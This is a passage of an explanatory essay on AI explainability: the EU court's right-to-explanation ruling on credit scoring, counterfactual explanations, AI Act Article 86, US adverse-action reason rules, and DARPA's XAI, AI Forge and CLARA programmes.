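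The judges based this on the purpose of the rules, since people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, not as a source of rights by itself. Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right about the main question. But the limits that Wachter and colleagues stressed remain, because the right applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects.

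Companies can no longer refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If they believe an explanation would reveal one, they must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

An explanation therefore has to be both faithful and understandable. The word "actually" seems to rule out a surrogate model that gives plausible reasons the real model did not use. CK's case also shows why somebody has to check explanations, since she was told her credit rating was good while the operator was told it was bad. She would have found it very hard to discover the reason herself. A bank that uses a large neural network could find it hard to meet both requirements, which is a practical argument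 for choosing an interpretable model.

### Whether a counterfactual explanation would be enough

The judges suggested that one way the company might satisfy the law in a case like CK's was to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed it in 2017 as a way to help people understand and contest decisions without revealing how a model works.

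To find one, a program looks for an altered application *x*′ that is as similar as possible to the real application *x* but gets the desired result *y*′. It minimises

*λ* · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first part is large if the model's output *f*(*x*′) is far from the desired result, and the program raises *λ* until the output is close enough. The second part measures how much the application has changed:

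*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ| / *m*ⱼ,

where *m*ⱼ is the typical spread of fact *j* among all applicants (the median distance from the median). Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in debts.

The refused applicant from the earlier example earns 30,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has never missed a payment. Suppose that the typical spread is 10,000 for income and 4,000 for debts, and that the program finds three changes that would each have got her the loan:

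| What changes | From | To | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 30,000 | 38,000 | 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.8 |
| Debts | 15,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 = 1.0 |
| Postcode | Her own | The next district | Depends on how one compares districts |

The program would choose the higher income as the closer of the two numerical changes, but only because applicants' incomes vary a lot. She may find it much easier to repay 4,000 than to earn 8,000 more.

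All three statements are true of the model, and anyone with access to it can confirm them by running it again, which is an advantage over a surrogate. But a true counterfactual can mislead her by what it omits. If the bank's letter says only that she would have got the loan with debts of 11,000, she will not learn that her postcode also made the difference.

That letter would probably not meet the Court's standard, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that she must also understand how it used them. A better letter might read:

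> Our system decided on your application automatically. It used your income, your debts, your payment history and your postcode. It would have approved the loan if you had owed 11,000 or less, if you had earned 38,000 or more, or if you had lived in the next district with the same income and debts.

This letter would have a good chance, although a national court would decide. The sentence about debts shows the applicant how to get a loan later, and the one about her postcode gives her a reason to contest the refusal. A bank that can choose which counterfactuals to send will probably prefer the first kind.

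Even the better letter doesn't guarantee that the limit will stay the same. If the bank retrains its model while she is paying off her debts, the new limit might be 9,000.

### The right in the EU's AI Act

People often make the final decision with an automated system's advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

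This right is broader than the one in the GDPR because it still applies when a human makes the decision, but the explanation may be less detailed. A bank could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by saying that a score counted heavily and that the loan officer also considered the applicant's short employment history, without saying how the model calculated the score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so applicants refused automatically would still rely on the GDPR.

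Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force. The National Law Review reported that month that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a lawyer might argue that the right already applies. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and applicants probably can't rely on it with confidence before December 2027.

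### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

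The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the reasons. With invented points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
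|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Debts | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Payment history | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 15 points short on debts and 4 on income, so debts are the main reason. If she is compared with everyone, the main reason is income, where she is 15 points short, against 12 on debts. This is a small example of how explanation methods disagree. Both answers are correct, because a main reason always depends on a comparison.

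This works well for a scorecard that adds up points, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so a lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else, such as where the applicant shops.

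A circular only gives the bureau's interpretation of the law. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue and rely on less guidance in future. Lenders therefore have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce the law as the circulars describe. But the duty to give specific reasons is in the act and the regulation, and withdrawing a circular doesn't change either of them.

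The American system is simpler than the European one because applicants get reasons without having to prove that a computer made the decision. But the reasons can be very brief. According to the commentary, lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so they may cite "length of residence" without explaining it. They also don't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

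### The toolkit and the principle of traceability

DARPA's programme ended in 2021 with the promised software library. The company Kitware assembled the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) from the teams' code and other material. Its package for making saliency maps, including maps made by hiding parts of an image, as RISE does, is still being developed. Developers can connect their own image classifier to the package and switch between methods without rewriting their code.

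The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded later work on this package as part of an effort to build tools for testing AI. DARPA got the reusable parts it had asked for, but the package's most likely users are engineers testing a model before anyone relies on it, while the 2016 call was about analysts and operators. Saliency maps have done little to help people with single decisions, so testing may well be the better use for them.

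Meanwhile, the department had adopted a principle that requires less of the models themselves. In February 2020, Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, told the armed forces to follow five ethical principles for AI, one of which was that systems should be *traceable*. Under this principle, relevant staff should appropriately understand the technology and how it was developed, and others should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

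The principle concerns a system's history more than its individual outputs. If the department keeps complete records of who trained a drone's network, on which simulated flights, and how it performed in tests, the drone is traceable even if nobody can say why it turned back over the river. People can't use such records to answer the first of DARPA's 2016 questions, "Why did you do that?", though the records could help with "When should I rely on you?"

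Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* reports that officials under President Biden turned the principles into detailed checklists for managers of AI projects, and that the Trump administration recommended further work on the checklists in 2025.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

That recommendation was part of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan describes much the same problem as DARPA's call did nine years earlier. Experts understand language models in general but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (White House, 2025). This makes the models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

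The plan recommends a new programme led by DARPA, together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI. It would cover interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness against people who try to trick them. Breaking Defense points out that the plan doesn't order any agency to carry out its recommendations.

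DARPA did take this one up, and in June 2026 it published a report with its two partners on a programme called AI Forge. The report (DARPA, 2026) proposes giving university researchers access to the leading AI companies' models and computing power to work on problems that matter to the military and the intelligence agencies. The three subjects are those in the Action Plan. DARPA defined the problems at a workshop with eight of the companies, according to its request for information, and then asked universities to say by 22 June what they could contribute.

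At that point, the AI Forge programme was still being planned. The agency was asking for information and had not yet invited bids, so there are no results to compare with those of XAI.

The NSF wants AI that is more reliable and predictable and "understandable to its operators", according to *All AI News and AI Intelligence*. This overlaps with DARPA's aim in 2016 that end users should understand and manage their systems. But the XAI teams could build or retrain their own networks, whereas the most capable models now belong to a few companies, and a university can't afford to train one. The programme manager, Matthew Marge, says in an NSF announcement that such research is difficult to do in either a company or a university alone.

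Interpretability also has a different role here. Alongside control and robustness, it seems to be mainly a way for specialists to find out whether a model is safe to use, as in the research on models' internal calculations. An operator would benefit if the specialists succeeded, but she might never see an explanation.

### CLARA: explanation by logical proof

DARPA began another attempt in February 2026 that is closer to the expert systems of the 1970s. The programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (DARPA's *CLARA*, 2026), aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules and can print the proof.

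*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by the programme's manager, Benjamin Grosof (2026), contrasts machine learning, which is widely applicable but error-prone and hard to explain, with automated reasoning, which is easy to verify and explain but works only in narrow fields. This resembles DARPA's 2016 chart, with "applicability" in place of accuracy. The change explains more fairly why expert systems lost, since they could be very accurate on problems that somebody had written rules for.

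One of Grosof's examples is a program called DeepProbLog, which can add up handwritten digits. A neural network reads each digit and gives probabilities, and written rules do the addition. Suppose the network thinks that the first digit is a 3 (0.9) or an 8 (0.1), and the second a 5 (0.8) or a 6 (0.2). The rules then give these probabilities for the sum:

| Sum | Proof | Probability |
|---|---|---|
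| 8 | 3 + 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 + 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 13 | 8 + 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 14 | 8 + 6 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The two parts learn together. If the correct sum is 9, training makes the network more likely to classify the digits as a 3 and a 6, or another pair that adds up to 9, even though nobody has labelled them.

The proof is faithful because the program used it to get the answer, as with MYCIN. But it starts from the network's output and can't explain why that output was a 3. The same limit would apply in more serious uses. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the program applied the rule correctly to the objects in its list. If the network had misclassified the bus as a lorry, the proof would still be valid, but the conclusion would be wrong.

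A bidder asked DARPA how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before the system may allow a school bus within the target of an attack. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the agency replies that systems should report how reliable their probabilities are, for example by giving upper and lower limits. That would help a commander, but it doesn't determine where to set the threshold, which isn't a question of logic.

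The programme also has to keep the calculations manageable. To describe every combination of 600 yes-or-no statements, a program would need 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440, but the groups must really be independent of one another.

CLARA's targets are stricter than XAI's 2016 targets in two ways. First, XAI teams could lose some accuracy, but a CLARA system may not make more errors than the best existing system. Second, Grosof counts an explanation as strong only if people can also edit the knowledge behind it in detail, whereas in 2016 letting users correct a system earned extra credit.

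The targets do much less to ensure that people understand the explanations. They require layered proofs that resemble ordinary step-by-step arguments, and apparently no step may expand into more than ten others. That still allows 1,000 steps three layers down. Grosof says that people without training in logic, such as a bank's compliance officer, can follow such proofs. His evidence is a 2015 pilot in which a program checked whether a bank was obeying a Federal Reserve regulation. He reports that the program was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual work it replaced and raised far fewer false alarms, but these figures don't measure how well anyone understood the proofs.

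One bidder asked DARPA whether logical proofs would be enough to show that a system was explainable, or whether teams should plan for the ethical review that experiments on people require. DARPA answered that it did not expect the development teams to need such a review, so they probably won't find out whether their explanations help people. The XAI programme, by contrast, had tested its explanations on thousands of people. Long before that, Swartout had found that an accurate trace of a program's steps can leave out what doctors want to know.

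CLARA is also smaller. A team can receive at most $2 million over the two years, about as much as DARPA expected to pay its most expensive XAI teams each year. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026. The first phase lasts 15 months, so the teams would finish it in September 2027 at the earliest.
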